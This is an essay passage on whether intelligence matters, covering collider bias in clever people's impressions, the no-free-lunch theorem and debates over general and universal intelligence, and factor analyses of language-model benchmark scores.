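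The calculation is easiest with the sum of a person's two scores and the difference between them. In the whole population, the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + (2 × .3) = 2.6, and the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − (2 × .3) = 1.4. Each score is half of the sum plus or minus half of the difference, and a little algebra then gives the correlation between the two traits:

*r* = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

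For everyone, the correlation is (2.6 − 1.4) / (2.6 + 1.4) = .3, as it should be. The filter removes all but the top 3% of sums, and most of those lie just above 3, so the variance of the sum falls to about 0.32. The variance of the difference stays at 1.4, because on bell curves like these the difference is independent of the sum. Among the people Taleb meets, the correlation is therefore (0.32 − 1.4) / (0.32 + 1.4), or about −.63.

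In the population, 15 more IQ points are associated with 0.3 standard deviations more awareness of rare events. Among Taleb's acquaintances, the same difference in IQ is associated with about 0.63 standard deviations less. He would be describing his acquaintances accurately but would be wrong about people in general.

Much weaker filters have a similar effect:

| The two scores must add up to more than | Share of the population who pass | Their average IQ | Correlation among them |
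|---|---|---|---|
| (no filter) | 100% | 100 | +.30 |
| 0 | 50% | 110 | −.19 |
| 1 | 27% | 115 | −.37 |
| 2 | 11% | 121 | −.51 |
| 3 | 3% | 127 | −.63 |

One reader objected that most valued traits are associated with IQ, and that a strong enough association would survive the filter. That is true, but with the threshold at 3, the traits would need to correlate at about .75 in the population before the apparent trade-off vanished. That is slightly higher than the correlation between the two mathematics tests in the Woodcock-Johnson battery.

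*Brilliant Jerks, Crazy Hotties, and Other Artifacts of Range Restriction* uses the same idea to explain much folk wisdom, including the belief that geniuses are unpleasant. The essay simulates 100 students whose school grades correlate at .80 with their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, then divides them among ten colleges by their combined rank on the two. Within most colleges the correlation becomes strongly negative, and in one it reaches −.98. A student with better grades than his classmates will nearly always have a lower SAT score, because with a higher one he would have gone to a better college.

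The essay adds that people at the very best company in an industry would see good traits go together, since no better company has taken the people who are good at everything. In the simulation, that holds only because grades and SAT scores start out so closely related. Among the top tenth, a correlation of .80 falls to about .2, while a correlation of .3 falls to about −.5. Intelligence and most character traits are much less closely related than grades and SAT scores, so even the most exclusive company should produce the illusion of a trade-off.

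### What the readers objected

The readers of tailcalled's essay mostly accepted the arithmetic, and disputed whether it explains anything about clever people in particular.

One of them pointed out that an average person's acquaintances are also a selected group. People with much more of both traits avoid him, and he avoids people with much less. The people he knows therefore have similar totals, so those with more of one trait tend to have less of the other. With the same starting correlation of .3, a person who knows only people whose scores add up to between −0.5 and 0.5 will see a correlation of about −.89, a stronger trade-off than Taleb's. If everybody has the illusion, it cannot explain why clever people would be more likely than others to doubt that intelligence matters.

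In reply, tailcalled changed the rule to reflect that people may want company that is high on the trait they value but close to their own level of intelligence. Someone now gets to know a person only if that person's awareness of rare events exceeds 1 plus half the squared distance between their levels of intelligence, with everything in standard deviations. For someone of average intelligence, the threshold rises equally for cleverer and less clever people, and the true positive correlation remains visible. For someone with an IQ of 140, an acquaintance with the same IQ needs an awareness above 1, but one with an IQ of 115 needs about 2.4 and one with an IQ of 100 needs nearly 4.6. The people he knows who are less clever than he is are therefore exceptionally aware of rare events, so intelligence again seems to go with lower awareness.

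The reply saves the proposal, but the direction of the illusion now depends on the rule for who becomes acquainted with whom, and nobody has measured which rule people actually follow. The same critic complained that tailcalled had picked the rule that gave the desired answer, and that it still ignored the other person's wishes, since nobody can spend time with people who refuse to spend time with him. The critic reckoned that a rule that included those wishes would lead a typical clever person to see a slight positive correlation. Another reader thought that, because both sides have to agree, most people's acquaintances differ from them only a little in any direction, which produces no illusion. On this view, only someone as sought after as Taleb can choose acquaintances purely by his own preferences, so the proposal may be right about him but wrong about clever people in general.

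The revised rule can be tested. It predicts that people's belief in the value of intelligence falls steadily as their own intelligence rises. A person well below average in intelligence should have the opposite illusion, because the cleverer people he knows would be the ones with exceptional amounts of the other trait.

Another worry was that the illusion would undo itself, because someone who concludes that intelligence has drawbacks should stop favouring clever company and would then no longer see the trade-off. This would be a serious problem if people deliberately chose their friends for intelligence. But jobs, universities, hobbies and social class sort people by ability whatever they prefer, and tailcalled thinks the filter may come from this sorting. One reader compared it to a city where restaurants with both bad food and bad drinks go out of business. The surviving restaurants seem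 to offer either good food or good drinks, and diners whose tastes change still have only those restaurants to choose from.

The same reader who raised this worry asked why the effect should single out intelligence. If a person prefers friends who are clever, kind and amusing, the argument seems to imply that he will come to think badly of kindness and humour too. But the distortion weakens as the number of traits grows. Suppose the traits are unrelated in the population and he meets only people in the top 3% on their total. Among those people, the correlation between any two traits is about −.78 if there are two traits in the total, −.21 if there are five, and −.10 if there are ten. The illusion therefore needs a person who cares about one thing above all and whose company something else has already sorted by intelligence. That describes Taleb rather well, but many people want friends who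 have half a dozen good traits.

There is very little evidence that clever people have the illusion. One reader had once been a Christian and mixed with people who were both clever and religious, so the theory predicts that clever people would have seemed to him less religious than others. To some extent they did. After he lost his faith and came to prefer unbelievers, clever people should have started to seem more religious, but they did not. He thought a simpler explanation was that very clever people really do tend to be less religious. Another reader said that the cleverest people he knew were also the kindest and the most willing to admit mistakes. In response, tailcalled cited a study in which IQ and agreeableness, the personality trait nearest to kindness, correlated at −.06. If that figure is typical, this reader's impression was mistaken, but in the opposite direction to the one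 the theory predicts.

The argument most needs a survey of what people of different ability believe about intelligence, and neither tailcalled nor the critics cite one. It would have to test people's ability, ask how much they think intelligence matters, and have them rate their acquaintances on intelligence and on whatever trait they value most. If the proposal is right, the doubters should be the ones whose ratings show a trade-off between the two. The bias is certain to exist in any group selected in the right way, but without such a survey its influence on what clever people believe is a guess.

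### Colleagues of similar ability

A simpler explanation involves only one filter. When a university department or an engineering firm admits only very able people, range restriction weakens the link between ability and success there, as it does in studies of employees. People who work there will correctly notice that their most successful colleagues are those who work hardest, choose good problems or get on with the boss. *Brilliant Jerks* makes the general point that once a group has selected its members strictly on one measure, only other measures can predict who does well inside it.

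People who have passed through this filter have trouble noticing it. In *The Parable Of The Talents*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites average IQs of around 150 to 160 for eminent scientists in some fields. He compares them to a group of people whose average height is seven feet, which any observer would take for a basketball team. The exact figures are doubtful, because test makers can find few people at that level to calibrate a test on, and Feynman's reported score was far lower. The comparison still explains how a scientist could honestly report that brains have little to do with success in his field, just as a basketball player who looked only at his teammates could say the same about height.

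This explanation requires clever people to see only a weak relation, which is what most sceptics report, and not a trade-off. It also has better support than the two-filter version, because nobody doubts that selective institutions narrow the range of ability, whereas the second filter has to be assumed. Mental tests also tend to correlate less strongly with one another among very able people. This would add to the effect, since colleagues could then learn less about one another from a single ranking by intelligence.

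### Unfairness and good manners

Some explanations appeal to wishful thinking. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls intelligence "the unfairest of all those cards" that life deals to people, more unfair than wealth, health or home country. He thinks that saying something else matters more is a way to avoid facing that unfairness. He expects this to tempt people with good cards as well as bad ones, much as both the rich and the poor like to say that money isn't important.

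One of Yudkowsky's readers disputed the ranking, arguing that a rather dim person born rich in the United States will have a much better time than a clever person born poor in the Congo. The objection seems right about people's lives as a whole, but Yudkowsky's explanation does not depend on the ranking. It requires only that differences in intelligence be unfair enough to make people uncomfortable. Because people can't give away IQ points as they can money, a clever person who feels guilty has few ways to ease the guilt other than deciding that the advantage is small.

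The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2012), blames hostility to intelligence research on social desirability bias, the tendency to say what sounds good instead of what is true. He argues that the hostility goes far beyond what the flaws in the research would justify. Half the population is below the median in intelligence by definition, but saying so sounds unkind. Caplan's evidence comes from the 2000 American National Election Study, in which interviewers rated the apparent intelligence of the people they had questioned, from very low to very high. The ratings looked nothing like a bell curve, and Caplan concludes that nice people do not call others stupid even in private.

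His readers offered several other explanations for the ratings. The sample overrepresented people with some college education. Some interviewers may have taken "average" to mean a minimum standard, and others may have compared the respondents with children rather than other adults. One reader suggested that a better test would make interviewers rank people with no ties allowed. Even perfect ratings would be evidence only about politeness towards individuals, and would not show that politeness makes people reject a field of research. Another reader gave a different motive for rejecting it. He feared what governments might do with the findings and was willing to see them suppressed even if they were true.

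Caplan's explanation applies to everybody, but good manners give clever people a stronger reason to play down intelligence. A clever person who says that intelligence matters a great deal seems to be boasting, whereas a person of ordinary ability who says so is being modest. It is therefore safer for the clever person to credit hard work or luck. Yudkowsky writes that he no longer tries so hard to play down his own intelligence, because doing so is just another way of drawing attention to it.

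Politeness explains what people say about intelligence better than it explains what they believe. A professor who tells students that persistence matters more than intelligence, but admits doctoral candidates on their test scores, has not been misled about the value of intelligence. Clever people's hiring decisions would be better evidence of what they think than their statements are.

### Failures that clever people see at close range

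Clever people also have good reasons for doubt, so we can't assume that a clever sceptic is biased. They know more about the failures of other clever people than outsiders do. Of Dollars And Data gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its partners included two economists who had won the Nobel Prize the year before. Somebody who worked there learned, correctly, that very high ability does not prevent failure.

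How much the failure of a fund run by brilliant people shows depends on how often other funds fail. Even if such funds failed half as often as others, some would still fail, and people would remember those failures longer because they are more surprising. Of Dollars And Data itself warns against drawing conclusions from single cases. Taleb's examples have a related weakness. According to Miessler (2019), in *How Nassim Taleb is Both Right and Wrong About IQ*, they were well-paid back-office staff at large investment firms, who Taleb thought had high IQs but had never become rich or famous. If a firm moves its boldest clever employees to the trading floor, the clever people left in the back office will be less bold, so they are a poor sample for judging how often cleverness and boldness go together. The staff Taleb described had also done well by most people's standards.

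Clever people who have met bottlenecks in their own work have a reason for doubt that is harder to explain away. A chemist's project might take twelve months, with two spent thinking and ten spent waiting for materials, instruments and permission. If she thought twice as fast, she would still need eleven months. She is right that cleverness isn't what holds up her work, and she is in a far better position to know this than someone who has only seen correlations between test scores and income.

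She also sees only what a little more ability would add to a project that already has plenty, and never how long the project would take somebody who couldn't have designed it. Most first-hand evidence from able people is limited in the same way. It is good evidence about the effect of a few more IQ points where everyone is already clever, but weak evidence about the effect of ability in general.

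Clever people may also find that others are wary of them. A reader of tailcalled's essay mentions an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent LessWrong author, that cleverness can be a disadvantage in dealings from which both sides could gain. The reader adds that intelligent people can get away with more serious dishonesty, and so may have to make visible sacrifices before anyone trusts them. A negotiator who has lost agreements because of this distrust has learned that intelligence can be a disadvantage, but also that other people consider it powerful enough to fear.

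### The charge that clever people overrate cleverness

Other critics think the bias runs the other way. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao argues that clever people overestimate how much cleverness matters. He observes that those who believe most firmly in artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's or broader, tend to be convinced that they are the smartest people around. "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods", he writes. In his account, these people have done very well in one kind of civilisation and credit their success to the trait they are proudest of, so when they imagine something far greater than themselves, they imagine more of that trait.

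Rao suspects that strength, cunning and beauty tempt their owners in the same way as intelligence, because a person can see the whole world through any of them. Most talents don't have this effect. Rao is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams, for example, but has never worried that somebody will discover one that destroys the world. His less flattering explanation of clever people's success is that they are specialised creatures in an environment that happens to suit them. The environment is temporary, but it looks permanent to them because it outlasts their lives.

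A group that admires intelligence may strengthen the habit. If members gain status by seeming clever, they will add more mathematics to a paper than the problem needs, and will talk more about a job candidate's brilliance than about her judgement or kindness. This charge is milder than Rao's, because a trait can be very important and still get too much attention.

This is a plausible account of how some enthusiasts think, and Yudkowsky's memoir supports it. His parents always told him that experience and maturity counted for more than intelligence. As a boy he concluded the opposite, that raw intelligence beats experience, and he calls this the most successful reverse psychology he has ever heard of. He didn't realise until his twenties that at eleven he couldn't have been more intelligent than his parents, and that they had used their intelligence to defeat itself. He was also once sure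 that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence, and he now counts this among the false beliefs that his enthusiasm produced.

Rao's direct evidence that intelligence matters less than intelligent people think is weaker. He points to the sad or unimpressive lives of people known for record IQs, and infers that intelligence has diminishing returns. But these people are also a selected group, because someone with an enormous IQ who founds a company or proves a famous theorem becomes known for that instead. People known only for their IQ are mostly those who did nothing more notable, so their careers would look disappointing however useful intelligence was. Brown and his co-authors, who started from everyone who took the tests, found no such levelling off.

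Rao also warns that a person who became twice as smart might be disappointed if he expected to be twice as successful. Given any of the correlations researchers have reported, he would be disappointed, but intelligence could still matter a good deal.

### What an explanation of a belief can show

Each side therefore has an explanation for why the other is mistaken. People who think intelligence matters say that clever doubters have narrow experience, feel guilty or are being polite, while doubters say that clever believers are flattering themselves. Both explanations could apply to the same person, since someone could privately overrate his intelligence and publicly play it down.

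An explanation of why someone holds a belief can show that his holding it is no evidence for it, if he would have come to believe it whether or not it was true. The belief may still be true, just as a room may be at 20 degrees when its thermometer is stuck there, but we need other evidence to find out. Collider bias may therefore be a reason to discount Taleb's impressions of the people he has met, but it has no bearing on his argument that ten quiet years can hide a ruinous risk. Rao's suspicions about vanity are likewise a reason to give little weight to a clever person's confidence that intelligence rules the world, but they don't affect the evidence from the Finnish trading records.

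Yudkowsky's memoir describes a case where ignoring this distinction did real damage. When he was young and expected superintelligence to solve everything, someone asked him how he knew it would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He already thought that people who play down intelligence are in denial, so he dismissed the question and went on believing that a superintelligence would necessarily be good, which he now calls his real wrong turn.

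## The argument that no intelligence can be general

The arguments so far have been about people, but some AI researchers use one that would apply to any mind, human or artificial. They hold that no intelligence can be general, because no method of learning is better than any other across all possible problems. The claim about learning methods is a proven result called the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert published it for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search in 1997. If the theorem also meant that no single system can be good at nearly everything, it would rule out superintelligence without any evidence from actual machines.

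### Eight rules and one guess

Suppose an unknown rule labels each of three objects, A, B and C, either 0 or 1. There are eight possible rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and another always guesses the opposite.

| Labels of A, B, C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | right | wrong |
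| 0 0 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 1 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 1 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 0 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 0 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 1 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 1 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight rules, and no method can do better, because whatever labels A and B have, exactly two rules fit them, and those two give C opposite labels. Even with a million objects, for every rule that fits the examples so far, another fits them equally well and gives the next object the opposite label.

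In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) illustrates the theorems' odd consequences with two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on data they have held back. One adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible rules, their predictions are equally good. Similarly, in a search for the lowest point of an unknown landscape, a method that heads downhill does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that heads uphill.

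### A world that favours some rules

These results depend on treating all rules as equally likely. Suppose instead that the rules 000 and 111 each have a probability of 30%, and the other six share the remaining 40%. Guessing "same as B" is then right 73% of the time, and guessing the opposite is right 27% of the time. The general formula is a sum over all possible rules:

expected score = Σ (probability of the rule) × (the learner's score on that rule)

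A learner does well to the extent that its scores match the probabilities, which describe the world. Wolpert writes that nobody should read the theorems as an argument for assuming that the probabilities are equal. He uses that assumption as a tool for proving other things.

He also warns that showing some rules are more likely than others isn't enough to justify a method, because one also needs to know which rules they are. If 010 and 101 were the rules with a 30% chance each, the two percentages would swap, and "opposite of B" would be the better guess.

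In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact conditions under which all search methods tie on a finite set of problems. Every problem must be equally likely, and shuffling the values within any problem must produce a problem in the set. The three rules that label a single object 1 form such a set. Someone looking for the 1 needs two tries on average, whatever order they look in. But only 15 of the 255 possible sets of the eight rules have this property, and with ten objects the share is below one in 10³⁰⁰. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people want to solve are unlikely to form such a set. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps gives something that no longer resembles a landscape. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), such ties occur only in a few extreme cases for problems defined over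 all the real numbers.

The remaining question is which regularities are common in the world, and whether different subjects share them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) studies this by measuring how far data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. Random lists nearly always have high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long lists. Of all possible lists of 1,000 labels, fewer than two in a million have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list.

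The labels in real data sets were far more compressible than that. Goldblum and his co-authors also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had nothing in common with photographs. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did similar untrained models. Goldblum and his co-authors conclude that much real data shares a kind of simplicity, and that a single flexible learner that favours simple answers can therefore work in many fields.

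Wolpert would reply that a preference for simplicity is one more assumption, and that nobody can prove from logic alone that the next problem will be simple. He is right, but this is the philosopher David Hume's problem of why the past should be any guide to the future. It applies equally to a specialised chess program, a physicist and a general learner, and the specialist does no better than the generalist when averaged over all possible problems.

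### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun's argument, made on a podcast in December 2025, is mainly about the human mind. He said people think of themselves as general because they notice only the problems they can grasp. Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?* quotes him as adding that many animals are better than people at some tasks. His main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because the brain doesn't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He also pointed out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

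In an earlier talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun called humans "highly specialized" and also said that machines could reach human-level intelligence, so this argument isn't a prediction that machines will remain weak.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that he conceded the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are general in the sense that, given enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it is amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

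In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answered that even if brains could in principle compute anything, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument gives a useful standard for generality. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible sets of answers, and a rule without any pattern needs a separate entry for each of them. Every finite system can hold only a tiny fraction of such rules, so if generality requires holding them all, a person and a pocket calculator both fail. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a program that tries every possible rule in turn would also learn anything computable, given unlimited time. People usually want to know how wide a range of tasks a system can learn with the time and memory it really has.

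Losing to a machine at chess shows a lack of strength at the game, and is only weak evidence of a narrow range. Someone who learns chess, plumbing and law moderately well has a wide range of abilities, even if some machine is better at each. Legg and Hutter gave a better chess example in *Universal Intelligence*. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the game, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

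### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They require any definition of the goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and argue that the well-known ones fail. Under one definition, a machine must match the versatility of a well-educated adult. They call this inconsistent because they argue that such an adult isn't general. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess this without testing an ever-growing list of tasks. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as infeasible for any system with finite resources.

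The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, yet few people find the name contradictory. Goldfeder and his co-authors expect this reply and answer that the wording of a field's main goal matters, because researchers who think of humans as general will settle for imitating them. That is a reason to aim for more than human abilities, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether one system could have a very wide range of abilities.

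Their own goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. Anyone who worries about a machine that surpasses people at everything would have much the same reason to worry about SAI.

The measure also lacks weights for different tasks. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and carpentry in a hundred hours, while another needs ten hours for each. Which one adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the two would learn equally well on average across all possible tasks, so any difference in their scores has to come from restricting the measure to useful tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, saying that their argument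 doesn't depend on the exact definition. But without a list of useful tasks and their weights, nobody can calculate the score, which is close to their own complaint about OpenAI's definition.

They make a more practical case for specialised systems. If a system has a fixed amount of energy, the more tasks it takes on, the less it has for each. Training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers concentrated on that problem. They write that the AI that does this work should not also be the one that folds our laundry.

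Someone who has learned algebra needs less effort to learn physics. This weakens the argument about energy, which would be decisive if each task had to be learned separately. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a mathematical version of this objection. They show that when a system learns several related tasks together, the guaranteed maximum gap between its performance on studied examples and on new ones shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of tasks. With nine tasks, the maximum is about a third as large. The result doesn't guarantee good performance if the tasks make conflicting demands on the system, so experiments are again needed to find out how much real tasks have in common.

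Goldfeder and his co-authors also concede that a single system could match the protein specialist if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Many large models already work roughly like this. Goldblum and colleagues found that a learner which tries many methods and keeps the best loses little by having so many to choose from. A user who gives such a system both proteins and laundry will see one system that does both, however it is divided inside.

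The paper also argues against building everything on models that generate text one piece at a time, because their errors compound. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of hundred-step answers contain no mistake. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them, so it has little bearing on a system that checks its own work.

Dhar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about terminology. They would keep "generality", which they define as expected performance over a range of tasks, and stop treating intelligence as a hidden trait that explains it. They add that an average can mislead, since one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones. Calculating their average also requires someone to decide how likely each task is.

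### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. Their formula gives an agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It might be a game in which the agent guesses how two coins will land and earns a reward for being right.
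- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue fails in the simple ones. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't claim a high score for people either. They call the human brain "quite specialised" for handling information from the senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might do better.

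Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Because this weighting makes some environments more likely than others, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, as they pointed out in reply to critics.

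The weighting also weakens the charge that the definition is unfeasible. The weights have a finite total, so all the environments beyond some level of complexity together add almost nothing to the score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary computer programs can come as close as one likes to the highest possible score. But their proof uses a table of memorised actions that could be enormous, so a high score may still be out of reach in practice.

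A more serious objection is that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which one measures the length of programs. Choosing it is like choosing a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for very intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

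Leike and Hutter showed how much the score can depend on the choice of weights. In one of their environments, an agent earns the maximum reward for ever if its first action is the right one, and nothing for ever if it isn't. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above .999 and every other agent scores below .001. The same method can put any computer program near the top, even one that does nothing. It can also put AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, near the bottom. Hutter had helped to devise both the measure and AIXI, and he and Leike conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

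The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice of machine has the same role as the probabilities of the eight rules, so the formula still requires us to say which problems matter. It is also hard to apply in practice because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore tried to build a test that approximates the score.

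*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for how those environments are weighted. The number sequence shows only that people prefer simple patterns. The fact that real data can be compressed is better support for the razor, although people chose which data to collect.

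### What the theorem rules out

No system can do better than chance on average over every conceivable rule, and any proof that a learner will succeed must assume something about the world. For any learner, some other learner does better on some problems. These limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person or a thermostat.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prevent one system from surpassing people at everything people do. A machine can beat humans on every problem that has a pattern, because the equal losses the theorem requires can all fall on problems without any pattern. Success on those problems is luck, and nobody has a reason to set them.

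Other mathematical results are more restrictive. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning can require an impossible amount of computation in the worst case, so no planner can be both quick and reliable in every environment. They accept that planning often works in practice because problems have some structure to exploit. These results don't show that the limit is near human ability. In chess, LeCun's own example, machines passed the best human players long ago, so there, at least, human ability was far below what is possible.

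## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Even if LeCun is right that no mind is fully general, the abilities AI systems have may rise and fall together. Researchers can study this much as Spearman did with people, by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems with a scoring rule) as a mental test.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of early models such as GPT-3 and found three factors: comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning; and language modelling, which is the skill of predicting the next word. They concluded that the capability of language models is not a single thing.

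But the three factors correlate with one another. Comprehension correlates at .51 with reasoning and at .43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlates at .22 with language modelling. Spearman's method gives a general factor with loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, .51 for reasoning and .43 for language modelling. This result is rough, because with so few models the true correlation between reasoning and language modelling could easily be zero. Still, finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one above them, any more than it does in people.

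In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), they found one dominant factor but preferred to call it achievement, because the benchmarks mostly reflected what the models had learned and gave little evidence of skill at unfamiliar problems.

Newer studies also find a dominant factor, including Krakauer's own study, Kearns's master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), and an analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026).

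| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | exploratory factor analysis | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | confirmatory factor analysis | about 66% for one factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | exploratory factor analysis | 72% of the shared variance for the largest of five factors |
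| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | principal axis factoring | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal component analysis | 90% for the first component |

The percentages are only loosely comparable. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variation that the tasks have in common, while Krakauer's method doesn't separate that variation from chance and the peculiarities of single tests. Even so, most of these figures are well above the 40% or 50% that *g* usually accounts for in people.

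### Why a model is not like a person taking a test

Suppose a school gave the same tests to all its pupils aged five to fifteen. The older ones would read, calculate and remember better, so scores on the different tests would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated among pupils of the same age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age, but most collections of AI models mix old and new. Newer models are generally trained with more computing power and data, which raises all their scores. In Krakauer's sample, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark.

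A shared correlation with release date is enough to produce a large general factor. If release date accounts for 64% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, each correlates with it at .8. The two benchmarks would then correlate with each other at .8 × .8 = .64 even if nothing else connected them.

To remove this effect, Krakauer drew a straight line through each benchmark's scores by date and analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive, with an average of .71. So models that did well for their date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. This is the best evidence in these studies for a general factor among models of similar date, although it comes from only 19 models.

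Kearns made a similar correction for size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−α(log *n* − β)))

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *c* is the score from guessing, β is the value of log *n* at which a model scores halfway between guessing and full marks, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. After Kearns subtracted these predictions from the actual scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. With 19 tasks and an average correlation of .48, a single component still accounts for at least (1 + 18 × .48) / 19, or 51%, of the variance.

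Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is an illusion, a proxy for model size. The thesis compares a standard analysis, in which one factor accounts for 72% of the shared variance, with a new one that includes size and uses S-shaped curves. In the new analysis, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But when Kearns ran it without size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size therefore made almost no difference, and the single large factor split because of the change in the curves. The new analysis also allows its factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them.

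Kearns also reasons backwards from a correlation, as do people who claim that IQ tests measure only privilege. If making a model larger gives it more general ability, the general factor will correlate with size because size is one of its causes. Holding size fixed then removes part of the ability itself. To show that the factor is only a proxy for size, Kearns would need evidence that size raises each ability separately.

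The other studies in the table do less to correct for this. Burnell and colleagues report correlations of .49 to .70 between their factors and the logarithm of model size, but they don't remove the effect of size. Haznitrama and colleagues describe no adjustment for date or size, so their 75% probably reflects a good deal of general progress.

Developers also train models to do well on known benchmarks. If a company gives a model extra training in mathematics, coding and science, all three scores will rise, even if the skills are unrelated. Krakauer points out this difference from human testing but takes most of the scores from the developers' own reports. Kearns's data come from a public leaderboard that ran the tests itself and published every result. This prevents companies from reporting only their best scores, but not from training for the tests.

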